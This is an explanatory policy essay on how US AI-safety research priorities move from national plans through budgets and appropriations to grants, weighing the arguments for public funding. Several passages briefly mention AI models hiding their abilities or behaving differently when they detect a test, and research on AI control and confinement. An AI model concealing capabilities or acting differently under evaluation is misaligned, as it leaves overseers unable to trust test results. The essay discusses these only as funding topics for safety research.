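# Government Research Funding for AI Risk Mitigation and Oversight

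## How a government research plan becomes funded work

A research roadmap is a public document in which a government sets priorities for its research money over several years, sometimes with spending targets. Several governments have published roadmaps for artificial intelligence, and some of them name reducing AI risks, or testing and supervising AI systems, as a priority. The main American example is the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan, which the White House first issued in 2016. A roadmap does not provide any money itself, and officials, members of Congress and reviewers make a series of further decisions before work starts on one of its priorities. They can drop the priority at nearly every step.

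The money can fund both AI safety research and oversight frameworks. AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. Interpretability research, for example, tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal workings. Parts of this research often appear in US documents under "trustworthy AI", "assurance", "reliability" or "security", so it can be hard to follow from one document to the next. An oversight framework is the set of tests, standards, reporting rules and institutions by which people outside a developer check and supervise AI systems. Oversight depends on safety research because the quality of a test depends on the science behind it, but oversight needs steadier funding. A university group can study interpretability on a grant of a few years, whereas a testing body needs permanent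 staff and computers, and a single year without funds can ruin it.

In the US, two White House offices tell agencies what research to propose. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the President on science, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) assembles the President's budget. OSTP can steer research but fund very little of it. It has a budget of about $8 million and some 33 positions, according to the House Science Committee's hearing briefing *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main federal funder of university computer science. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the national measurement and standards agency, houses the government's AI testing centre, CAISI (called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025 and CAISSI since autumn 2026). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency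 (DARPA) runs fixed-term research programmes with technical goals.

### From the plan to the President's budget

A committee of agencies usually writes a multi-year plan. The OSTP director manages the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). The agencies agree on the wording, and they tend to drop a topic, or keep only a sentence on it, if no agency wants responsibility for it.

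The U.S. Congress can write parts of a plan into law through an authorization, which creates a programme and may cap its funding. The *National AI Initiative Act* of 2020 supported research by backing a network of AI research institutes, and oversight by directing NIST to create a framework for managing AI risks. But *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023) explains that an authorization provides no money by itself, and that Congress need not fund everything it has authorized. For 2027, Congress authorized $18.9 billion for NSF, and the President requested $4.0 billion, about a fifth of that amount. Congress can also fund a programme that has no authorization, because the rule against doing so is only a rule of the two chambers.

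Each year, OSTP and OMB issue a priorities memo in which they tell agencies what research to put in their next budget requests. The directors of OSTP and OMB signed the current memo, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), on 21 July 2026. It covers fiscal year (FY) 2028, which runs from 1 October 2027 to 30 September 2028. Agencies are to account for the guidance "as appropriate", which gives agency heads considerable discretion. An agency that skips a topic breaks no rule, but it still needs approval for its request from OMB, whose director signed the memo.

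Kratsios and Vought were firmer about how agencies fund research than about which subjects they fund. Every agency with at least $3 billion for research and development in FY 2026 had 90 days, until 19 October 2026, to submit an action plan on practices such as longer grants, prizes and "fast grants" that reviewers decide on in under a month. The plans did not cover the choice of subjects, which went through the ordinary budget process.

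Next the agency drafts its request. NIST is part of the Department of Commerce, so the department reviews NIST's draft before OMB does. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, describes both reviews as aligning the request with the administration's priorities. Either reviewer can remove an item. The July memo also calls for agencies to shift money "within budget guidance levels", so a new priority will usually have to displace something that already has staff and defenders.

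The President then sends Congress one budget for the whole government. The legal deadline is the first Monday in February, which is 1 February 2027 for the FY 2028 budget. Presidents often miss it, and the FY 2027 request came out in April 2026. The budget is a proposal that Congress can ignore.

### What Congress decides

An appropriation is a law that gives an agency "budget authority", normally for one fiscal year. Budget authority is the power to sign agreements that commit the Treasury to pay. With few exceptions, the executive branch may not spend more or less than Congress appropriated, or use the money for another purpose.

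Congress funds agencies through twelve regular appropriations bills, each with its own subcommittee in the House and in the Senate. The Commerce, Justice and Science bill funds OSTP, NSF and NIST, and the defence bill funds DARPA. A roadmap that assigns university research to NSF, standards to NIST and a technical programme to DARPA therefore depends on two sets of legislators who write their bills separately.

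Each subcommittee questions agency officials and collects requests from other members, who may ask for an amount of money or for particular wording. In April 2026, for example, House members urged the leaders of the Appropriations Committee to fund NIST's AI work in full, including interpretability and testing (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). The subcommittee chair then offers a draft bill, which members amend in a session called a markup. The full committee holds its own markup before the bill goes to the floor. In the Senate, it may take 60 votes to end debate. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the President must sign it.

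A larger total budget does not necessarily mean more money for a particular priority. For FY 2027 the President requested $854 million for NIST, and the House markup provided about $1.3 billion. Nearly all of the difference went to a manufacturing programme that the President wanted to close and to local projects chosen by members of Congress. Gates and Szakal report that the markup included $725 million for laboratory programmes, whose account also pays for NIST's AI work, slightly less than the $729 million the President requested.

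The FY 2026 act, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), provides $7.2 billion for NSF's main research account and $1.2 billion for NIST's, in paragraphs that do not mention AI. The AI figures are in report language, the written explanations that the Appropriations Committees attach to their bills and to the final act. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the FY 2026 passages, in which negotiators called for "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement science, and "up to $10,000,000" to expand that work through CAISI. "No less than" sets a minimum, while "up to" sets only a maximum, so an agency could spend nothing and stay within it.

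The floor for the AI money is set in report language, which does not bind an agency unless a law incorporates it by reference, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regular Appropriations Acts*. The FY 2026 act's paragraph on NIST research does this for $405 million of local projects backed by members of Congress, which must receive the amounts listed in a table in the explanatory statement. The paragraph does not do the same for the AI money. A university laboratory on the members' list therefore had a firmer legal claim to its funds than the government's AI testing centre had to its own.

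In practice the difference is smaller. The negotiators wrote in the statement accompanying the act, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, that agencies should also comply with the House and Senate reports. Saturno and Lynch observe that agencies tend to follow such language, and agencies have good reason to, since the same committees write the next year's bill.

Congress usually finishes its regular appropriations bills late. Between FY 1977 and FY 2023, it enacted all of them before the fiscal year began only four times, most recently for FY 1997. When it misses the date, it can pass a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps agencies running, usually at the previous year's rate. Most continuing resolutions bar agencies from starting new programmes, so the delay affects new priorities much more than existing grant programmes, which continue at last year's level.

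If Congress passes neither a regular appropriations bill nor a continuing resolution, the affected agencies have to stop most of their work. This happened at the start of FY 2026. According to COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026), the 43-day shutdown ended with a continuing resolution that ran to 30 January 2026. The President signed the full-year act on 23 January, almost four months into the fiscal year.

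Congress acted early to postpone its decision on FY 2027 funding. On 1 September 2026, before Congress had passed any of the twelve regular appropriations bills, the House cleared a continuing resolution that lasts until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). It became Public Law 119-103 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*).

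Congress sometimes funds agencies for a whole year through a continuing resolution instead of a regular appropriations bill. The Congressional Research Service counts 16 laws since FY 1977 that did this for at least one of the regular bills. Congress funded NSF and NIST this way in FY 2025. A new priority in the FY 2025 requests could therefore pass every stage inside the executive branch, only for Congress to mostly extend the previous year's funding.

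### From appropriation to award

After the law takes effect, each agency writes a spending plan that divides its lump sums among programmes. The FY 2026 negotiators wanted these plans within 45 days of enactment, by 9 March 2026. They also barred agencies from cutting any programme listed in the report unless the committees approved. This protects an AI programme only if the report names it. On 16 June 2026, more than eight months into the fiscal year, Gates and Szakal still listed NIST's FY 2026 spending plan as under review in the executive branch.

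For research outside government, the agency then publishes a call for proposals. Its programme staff turn a phrase such as "trustworthy AI" into eligibility rules, topics and award sizes, and they can write a call so broad that applicants working on safety compete with everyone else. Reviewers rank the proposals, and the agency chooses which to fund. An executive order of August 2025 added a review by senior political appointees for discretionary awards. A proposed OMB rule would make much broader changes to how agencies award grants, but Congress has blocked it until the current continuing resolution ends.

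Many good proposals fail at this last stage because there isn't enough money. In 2021 Sethuraman Panchanathan, then the director of NSF, told Congress that the agency was funding only half of what it could. NSF now funds about 18% of the proposals it receives. According to the House Science Committee, NSF estimates that the share would fall to 7% under the President's FY 2027 request. At that rate, even a topic featured prominently in a call for proposals could yield only a handful of projects.

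### How long it takes

According to NIST's calendar, its budget office was working on three fiscal years at once in June 2026. The FY 2026 spending plan was under review, the FY 2027 bill was going through markups, and work on the FY 2028 request had begun. The July memo applies to the FY 2028 request. That fiscal year begins on 1 October 2027, so money requested under the memo can arrive no earlier than 14 months and 10 days after Kratsios and Vought signed it.

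That date assumes that Congress passes the FY 2028 act on time. The table below assumes instead that the act is as late as the FY 2026 act was, and that the 45-day rule for spending plans stays. For illustration, it also assumes that the call, review and award take six months and that NSF's research money stays available for two years, as Congress allowed in FY 2026.

| Event | Date | Months after the memo |
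|---|---|---|
| OSTP and OMB sign the priorities memo | 21 July 2026 | 0 |
| FY 2028 begins | 1 October 2027 | 14 |
| President signs the appropriation | 23 January 2028 | 18 |
| Spending plans fall due | 8 March 2028 | 19½ |
| First awards | September 2028 | about 25½ |
| NSF's last day to commit the money | 30 September 2029 | 38 |

If NIST's spending plan were again still under review in mid-June, the fourth step would slip to nearly 23 months after the memo. A priority that first appeared in a multi-year plan would have been waiting even longer, since that plan came out.

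An agency can move faster by using money it already has. NSF may commit its FY 2026 research funds until 30 September 2027, and NIST's research funds do not expire. Because the law provides both as lump sums, the head of either agency can open a call for proposals on a topic without waiting for FY 2028. The money must then come from another programme, and if the appropriations committees have named that programme in their report, the agency needs their approval first.

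## The arguments for and against public funding of AI safety research

Money for a new priority usually comes from an existing programme, so supporters of public funding for AI safety research have to explain why the government should pay for it. On 29 April 2025, a notice in the Federal Register (2025) invited comments on the next national AI research plan, and two of the replies set out much of the disagreement. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asked for more federal research on reliability, interpretability and testing in *Securing America's AI Future* (2025). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that promotes new technology, wanted the plan to concentrate on getting AI into use, as it explained in *Comments to OSTP and NITRD*.

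### Safety knowledge as a public good

Economists call something a public good if any number of people can use it at once and nobody can stop others from using it. A published test for dangerous behaviour in AI models fits that description. The firm that develops the test bears all the cost but receives only a fraction of the benefit, so firms will develop fewer tests than are worth having. Supporters of public funding conclude that the government should pay for the worthwhile tests that firms don't develop.

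Suppose, for example, that a test for catching models that hide their abilities costs $10 million to develop. Five AI developers would each save $4 million through fewer accidents, and customers and the public would save another $20 million combined.

| Who weighs the cost | Benefit they count | Net gain if the test costs $10 million | Net gain if it costs $25 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | $4 million | −$6 million | −$21 million |
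| All five developers together | $20 million | +$10 million | −$5 million |
| Society as a whole | $40 million | +$30 million | +$15 million |

Suppose a $10 million AI safety test would return $4 to society for every dollar spent, but none of the five developers who could use it would build it alone. They could split the bill, but each would do better to let the other four pay $2.5 million apiece and use the test for free. If the test cost $25 million, the developers would not build it even if they cooperated perfectly.

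*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI testing, uses α for the share of a test's social value that its producer can capture. In the example, α is 4/40, or 0.1. A developer pays for a test only if α times the social benefit exceeds the cost, so a $10 million test would have to be worth more than $100 million to society before any one firm built it. The paper also predicts that the shortage of tests will get worse as AI improves, because more will depend on valid tests and those that models have outgrown will need replacing.

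Some safety work pays for itself. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The supplier decides how much to spend on safety training and then bargains with each business over a fee. The businesses can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. The supplier's spending makes every business's product safer, but the supplier recovers only the part of that gain it can win back in fees, so it may spend too little. The businesses generally spend more than would maximize the industry's total profit, because each hopes to gain on its rivals. The model covers everyday failures such as bad advice, but not catastrophes. It also contains no data on actual spending, so it can't measure the size of any shortfall it identifies.

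A critic can accept these arguments and still reject grants. If developers do too little because other people bear the harm, a law could make them liable for it or require them to insure against it, so that firms pay instead of taxpayers. But liability works poorly when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies these as the cases where firms have least reason to invest. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) is sympathetic to compulsory insurance, partly because insurers or AI firms might pool money for joint research. It still considers public grants essential for exploratory safety research, which has high upfront costs and mostly benefits people who did not pay for it. The case for grants is strongest for research into new safety methods, because liability and insurance do more to encourage firms to apply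 existing ones.

### Findings that firms have little reason to publish

An AI developer decides what its safety staff study and what they may publish, and it holds the logs of how its products behave in use. Bad news about a product can drive away customers or bring in regulators. The public record will therefore tend to understate problems unless people outside the companies do some of the research.

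*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability published by five leading companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes subjects such as medical and financial use, persuasion, misinformation or the companies' own legal liabilities. This complicates the argument that companies neglect these subjects to protect their products, because academics have no product to protect and neglected them almost as much. The paper attributes the neglect to limited access to data, since only the companies can see user logs, incident reports and internal test results. If this explanation is right, a grant without access to data would change little.

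Companies also publish plenty of unflattering material. Anthropic has reported that criminals used its Claude models for recruitment fraud and malware. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on tasks with easily checked answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

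These disclosures were voluntary, though, and a company can stop making them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows their limits. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, unusual access so that it could judge how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Commercial secrecy explains the redactions at least as well as embarrassment does, but in either case outsiders cannot check METR's conclusions.

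### Expertise outside the companies

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, calls AI risk "a public problem in private hands". The government is responsible for national security, so it has to judge developers' claims about their systems, but most of the people able to do this work for those developers. Unless the government pays for its own expertise, it has to rely on what the companies tell it.

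Egan and colleagues give an example of how unreliable companies' promises can be. In 2024 Google promised to report publicly on what its AI systems could do. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro the following year, it took three weeks to publish a short description of the model and more than a month to publish a fuller safety evaluation. Some of the necessary knowledge also exists only inside government. Since early 2024 Anthropic has relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration to help assess nuclear risks from its models, which the company could not properly do alone.

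The weak point in the case for public funding is that it does not make testers independent of developers. A government tester who needs a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model has a reason to avoid offending that developer, and may hope to work there one day. METR had skilled staff and a great deal of access, but Anthropic still decided what the public could read. Egan and colleagues partly concede this by proposing that OSTP and CAISI prepare a plan for compulsory information sharing and testing in case the voluntary arrangements fail. Such powers would be of little use to an agency without experts to interpret the results, so the government needs those experts whether or not it gets the powers.

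### National security and public trust

Armed forces and intelligence agencies can't safely rely on a system if they can't predict how it will fail, and the public may reject technology it distrusts. Research that makes AI more reliable helps with both problems, so even people who aren't worried about catastrophe have reasons to fund it. CNAS put robustness, reliability and interpretability first among its research areas for this reason. It described the lack of interpretability as an operational risk and an obstacle to wider government use of AI.

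On trust, Egan and colleagues cite a 2024 Pew survey in which twice as many Americans expected AI to harm the country over the next two decades as expected it to help. They warn that one serious accident could do to AI what Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did to nuclear energy in the US, where approvals for new reactors stopped for more than 30 years.

The nuclear example supports the case for public funding less than it appears to. By proponents' own account, the containment systems at Three Mile Island worked as designed and nobody died, yet the public turned against reactors. Proponents also cite aviation, where federal safety rules reassured passengers and the industry grew, though they admit that aircraft fail in more obvious ways than AI does. Regulation built that trust, and research grants helped only indirectly, by giving regulators a sound basis for testing.

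The argument for public funding is stronger when the government itself uses AI. A defence ministry that buys AI has needs that few commercial customers share, and it can hardly expect companies to meet them at their own expense.

### Public money beside private money

Opponents argue that public money will either replace what firms would have spent anyway or be too small to matter by comparison. American firms invested an estimated $109.1 billion in AI in 2024, according to CNAS, about 2,000 times the $55 million that congressional negotiators set as the minimum for NIST's AI research in FY 2026. The companies also already do a good deal of safety research. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, safety and reliability made up about 15% of the companies' papers on generative AI and about 12% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than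 any of the universities.

The comparison with $109.1 billion is a poor one because most of that money pays for building and selling products. A $10 million test that no firm will pay for has the same value to society whether the industry spends $1 billion or $100 billion on data centres.

The best direct evidence on displacement comes from *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019 working paper; published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, 2025), which tests whether firms spend less of their own money on research and development (R&D) when the government spends more. A simple comparison would mislead, because governments may favour industries that were about to grow anyway. The paper therefore uses defence budgets, which rise and fall with wars, elections and terrorist attacks, and which matter far more to some industries (aerospace) than to others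 (textiles). It combines each national change in defence R&D with an industry's usual share of that spending to predict how much public money the industry would get, then checks whether private R&D moved with the prediction.

Public money attracted private money both in data on 26 industries in the OECD countries over 23 years and in separate data on French firms from 1980 to 2015. On average, 10% more government-funded R&D led to 5% to 6% more privately funded R&D. In the American aerospace industry in 2002, $3.0 billion of publicly funded defence research brought in an estimated $1.9 billion more from firms, or 64 cents for each public dollar.

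A second study, by Pallante, Russo and Roventini, examined military R&D from 1968 to 2017 across American states instead of industries. It also found a positive effect, but only about a quarter as large: a 1% increase led to between 0.11% and 0.14% more private R&D, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2021).

These percentages do not carry over to AI safety. If adding $5.5 million (10%) to NIST's $55 million raised private AI investment by 5%, the increase would be about $5.5 billion, or roughly $1,000 for each public dollar, which is implausible. The estimates come from industries where public money was already a large share of the total, and in the French data the public money went to the firms themselves rather than to universities. Moretti and colleagues add that earlier studies of public research subsidies had mixed results, and that their own study did not compare defence research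 with other kinds of public research.

They also explain how displacement could happen. If the supply of specialists is fixed, more public money raises their pay or moves them between employers, and total research hardly grows. This is a real danger in the short run because AI safety is a small field that competes with AI companies for staff. Grants that train new researchers reduce the danger, while grants that hire established ones can increase it. The companies do not seem to fear displacement, though they benefit from research that others pay for. In its comments on the national plan, Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives whose members include some of the largest AI developers, described federally funded research as vital to private innovation.

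### Safety results that speed up capability

Some people who take AI risks seriously oppose safety grants because the research could speed up the development of dangerous systems. To make a system safer, researchers usually have to understand it better or control it more precisely, and a developer can use either ability to build a more powerful product. Publicly funded researchers normally publish their results, which makes them available to every developer.

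The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Tsoy lists it among the ordinary ways of making models safer, and it also made chatbots good enough to sell. In a more recent case, METR assessed Anthropic to study a risk, and the company said that much of the evidence would have helped its competitors.

Funders could keep results secret, but safety research would then lose much of what makes it a public good. Critics of defence research have long made a similar complaint, that secrecy keeps its benefits from reaching civilian firms. A better answer is to choose projects carefully, because the danger varies greatly between them. A test that reveals whether a model would help somebody make a weapon does not make the model any better at its work, while a technique that makes models follow instructions more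 closely does. Companies are already searching hard for such techniques and would probably find them soon without a grant, but they have much less reason to develop the tests. The objection is therefore a weak reason to fund no safety research at all.

How much weight it deserves also depends on whether faster progress in AI is a cost. Many people in government think the opposite.

### Benefits first

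ITIF accepted the range of topics in the existing national plan but objected to its emphasis. It said that many of the plan's nine strategies aim chiefly at reducing risk, as if the benefits would follow once the risks were managed. ITIF argued that a safer system will not necessarily be usable, or be adopted where it is needed. It concluded that a plan built around preventing harm would miss much of the good that AI could do, and that the guiding goal should be "unlocking AI". ITIF pointed to France, Germany and the European Commission, which were all turning public research towards the use of AI.

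The difficulty with ITIF's argument is that companies already have a strong incentive to unlock AI's benefits, since they can charge for them. In the earlier example, this is the case where α is high and public money adds least. Federal policy also already leans the way ITIF wanted. In July 2026 the US government pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research, even though it expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). ITIF has a fair answer for some fields, though. Collecting better data on schools, infrastructure or public health earns little money, so the benefits there suffer from the same market failure as safety does.

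In practice the two sides would often fund the same work. ITIF's main example is Pingoo AI, a tool the Veterans Health Administration is testing to give diabetic veterans health information. The agency needs to know which design choices make the answers reliable, and ITIF complained that little research answers that question. CNAS would classify a project on it as reliability research.

ITIF and CNAS differ on research that doesn't directly improve a product, such as studies of whether models behave differently when they detect a test, or of how much a model could help somebody build a biological weapon. Such studies would rank low under ITIF's guiding goal, but they pass one of the tests CNAS proposed for federal funding, which is that companies lack commercial incentives to do or publish the work.

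### Models and computing power

Researchers outside the AI companies may be unable to do useful safety research however much money they get. The newest models are the most important to study, but a few companies control them, and experiments on them need enormous computing power. Egan and colleagues report that the US has 74.4% of the world's computing power for AI and that private owners hold almost 94% of that. Everyone else in the US, including all universities and federal laboratories, shares roughly 5% of the world total. The companies' generative AI papers are also more influential. Strauss and colleagues counted about 78 citations per company paper and about 22 per university paper.

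How much this matters depends on how much safety progress needs computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) concludes that developers who want more computing power for safety research have to take it either from customers or from research on making AI more capable. It also finds that if much safety progress happens without dedicated computing power, adding more contributes relatively little. Studies of human experts, analysis of accidents and the theory of supervision need hardly any. Researchers can also run experiments on open-weight models, which anyone can download, though these are usually somewhat less capable than the best models.

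Other work, such as testing a model before its release, does need the newest systems. CNAS proposes expanding the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time, but acknowledges that it offers only a fraction of what leading companies have. Funders can buy more computing time, but not an unreleased model or a company's user logs. For those, Strauss and colleagues recommend structured access to company data, with legal protection for firms that provide it.

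### Speed

Public funding may be too slow. If AI changes completely between the decision to fund a project and the first results, the results will be about systems that nobody uses any more.

A rough test can use METR's 50% time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI agent will complete in half of its attempts. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) had earlier measured a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, which serves as a slower case.

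On the budget calendar set out earlier, money requested under the July 2026 priorities memo reaches its first researchers after about 25.5 months. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that is 7.1 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 136. The other rows of the table use the same calculation.

| Delay | Months | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth in horizon | Doublings at 7 months | Growth in horizon |
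|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call, review and award, with money in hand | 6 | 1.7 | 3 times | 0.9 | 1.8 times |
| Memo to start of FY 2028 | 14.3 | 4.0 | 16 times | 2.0 | 4 times |
| Memo to first awards | 25.5 | 7.1 | 136 times | 3.6 | 12 times |
| Memo to NSF's last day to commit the money | 38 | 10.6 | 1,500 times | 5.4 | 43 times |

If the faster trend held and a model could manage a one-hour task when the directors signed the memo, its successors could manage a task of three and a half working weeks by the time of the first award. Task length would then double ten more times during a three-year grant. The stages before the memo also take time. The National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) is dated 3 April 2026, just over 11 months after the call for comments on the national plan, which is long enough for another three doublings.

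The trend may not hold for that long. Egan and colleagues report that GPT-4, released in March 2023, could complete software tasks that take people five minutes, and that GPT-5, two and a half years later, could complete tasks of two hours and 17 minutes. That is 27-fold growth over a period somewhat longer than the funding delay. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the delay to the first awards would span between 6.4 and 7.9 doublings. It found the horizons themselves much less certain.

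More seriously, the time horizons may not describe real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google, at an 80% success rate. The extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's, and the gap was growing. The doublings in the table therefore apply to software tasks whose answers a computer can check, and progress elsewhere is probably slower. Even at the seven-month rate, horizons would grow twelvefold before the first researcher received any funding.

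The White House also objects to delay, and wants to move billions of dollars away from "slow consensus peer review" (Collins, 2026, *White House wants to shift billions of dollars of research funding away*). But review causes only a small part of the delay. Most of the wait is for the budget, so if the last stage took one month instead of six, the first awards would still come 5.7 doublings after the memo.

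Only some AI safety research would still be useful after the delays of public funding. A study of how to bypass one 2026 model's safeguards, or a measurement of that model's capabilities, would be worthless to a funder in 2028. A fixed set of test questions is useful only until models can answer nearly all of them. Safety measures also become outdated if they assume that AI can't do something, such as work unsupervised for a week.

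Research on people and on measurement stays useful much longer than research on a particular model. A careful record of how long experts take to complete tasks keeps its value when a better model appears, and public grants suit the slow, expensive work of collecting it. When METR revised its tests in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and it used estimates for the rest. Methods for checking whether a test measures what it is meant to also stay useful, as do techniques for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. CNAS recommended research that assumes continued rapid progress, because such research would be most valuable in the cases where AI's effects were greatest.

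AI also seems fairly unlikely to take over research that depends on judgment, at least for now. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. But the newest models were "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from clearly below it a year earlier, so a funder planning for 2028 should not assume that the gap between models and human researchers will last.

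## What US national AI research plans have said about risk

ITIF and CNAS hoped to reshape the third version of the National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan. The Obama administration issued the first in 2016, the first Trump administration updated it in 2019, and the Biden administration updated it again in May 2023. All three versions call for research on AI risks. The second Trump administration kept several of the same topics in 2025, mostly for defence reasons, and then left them out of its July 2026 instructions to agencies.

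### Three versions of one plan

The 2016 plan had seven strategies, each with its own chapter. The 2019 update added an eighth, on partnerships with companies. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) keeps all eight and adds a ninth, on international work. The table lists the strategies by shortened title, with the length of each chapter in the 2023 version.

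| Strategy | First included | Pages in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Long-term investment in fundamental and responsible AI research | 2016 | 6 |
| 2. Collaboration between people and AI | 2016 | 3 |
| 3. Ethical, legal and societal implications | 2016 | 4 |
| 4. Safety and security of AI systems | 2016 | 2 |
| 5. Shared datasets and environments for training and testing | 2016 | 4 |
| 6. Measurement through standards and benchmarks | 2016 | 5 |
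| 7. Workforce needs | 2016 | 4 |
| 8. Public-private partnerships | 2019 | 3 |
| 9. International collaboration | 2023 | 4 |

The 2016 plan's chapter on safety and security covered explainability, users' trust, checks that a system works as intended, defence against attacks, and long-term safety. The long-term safety passage dealt with AI that can rewrite its own software. Officials wanted research on systems that monitor themselves for departures from their designers' goals, ways to confine a system during testing, and methods for a system to work out what people value. AI safety researchers still work on all of these problems.

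The 2023 chapter has two parts, one on building safe AI and one on securing it. It still mentions existential risk from self-modifying AI, but its summary is mostly about ordinary engineering. The summary calls for agencies to support research on testing, verification (whether a system meets its specification), validation (whether it does what people need), and protecting AI systems and their data from attack. An agency could fund much useful work under that description without studying loss of human control.

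The chapter on ethical and social effects broadened between 2016 and 2023. In 2016 it was mainly about designing fairness, transparency and accountability into AI systems. By 2023 the Council also wanted research on AI's wider social effects and on using AI to address social problems, along with measures of accountability, fairness, privacy and bias. The summary of the 2023 plan puts explainability in this chapter, with privacy, rather than with safety and security. Explainability overlaps heavily with what AI researchers now call interpretability, and a later administration with little interest in the rest of the chapter kept it under that name.

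The versions differ less on measurement. All three call for technical standards, benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing systems) and places to test AI, and for involving AI developers and users in this work. The 2023 version adds standards for auditing and monitoring AI systems. This part is closest to an oversight framework, because an auditor needs an agreed standard to check a system against.

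The Council also addressed risk in chapters mainly about other subjects. Under the first strategy, it wanted ways to measure and manage the risks of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Under the second, it wanted research on reducing human misuse of AI.

The Council wrote in its introduction to the 2023 plan that to seize AI's opportunities, the country "must first work to manage its risks." ITIF's complaint that the plan put risk before benefit fairly describes that sentence but fits the chapters less well. The chapters on ethics, safety and measurement take up 11 of the 35 pages, and the one on safety and security is the shortest of the nine. The longest chapter is largely about making AI more capable, with passages on general-purpose systems, perception, robots and hardware. Page counts are only a rough guide to priorities, and the plan does not rank its strategies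 or divide any money between them.

The makeup of the 2023 plan's writing team helps explain the plan's interest in measurement. Ten of the 27 members came from NIST. Of the agencies best placed to fund safety research, NSF had one member and DARPA had none, although an NSF official helped lead each of the committees above the team.

### The legal duty to have a plan

Administrations issued the first two versions of the plan voluntarily, but the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 made the plan a legal requirement. Congress enacted it on 1 January 2021 as one division of a much larger law (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). The Act gave a committee of agencies two years to write a strategic plan for AI and required an update at least every three years.

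The Act also requires the committee's plan to set goals, priorities and measures of progress for several kinds of work, including research on safety, security, bias and other social issues. A president can greatly change the plan's emphasis, but a plan with nothing on safety would be hard to reconcile with the Act.

Congress set no penalty for a late plan. The 2023 update came out about four months after the two-year deadline, and the next was due by May 2026. The Act links the plan to funding by requiring the committee to propose a coordinated AI budget to OMB each year, but neither OMB nor Congress has to accept it.

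### The attempt to replace it

In its *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the National Science Foundation asked how to rewrite "the previous administration's" plan so that the US would lead the world in AI. It wanted priorities for the next three to five years, particularly for work "that industry is unlikely to address". Respondents had 30 days to submit up to ten pages.

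That criterion should favour safety tests, which firms have too little reason to pay for, but the officials emphasised other subjects. Their twelve examples of possible priorities included new computer hardware, AI for scientific discovery, national security and cyberspace operations. One example was "research into AI standards, security and reliability", and another mentioned robustness. None mentioned interpretability, loss of control or AI's ethical effects. The list was explicitly open-ended, so it did not rule those subjects out, but applicants could not have cited it to support work on them.

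The White House was more specific three months later, in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the text as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Most of the plan is about removing regulation, building infrastructure and getting AI into use, but two sections deal with research on AI risks.

The first section covers interpretability, control and robustness, and it begins by conceding that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. The White House recommended three actions:

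- DARPA should lead a technology programme on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, with help from CAISI and NSF. A system has adversarial robustness if it keeps working properly when somebody is deliberately trying to make it fail.
- OSTP should make the same three subjects a priority in the coming strategic plan.
- Several agencies and universities should organize a hackathon, an event at which participants would probe AI systems for security flaws and other weaknesses.

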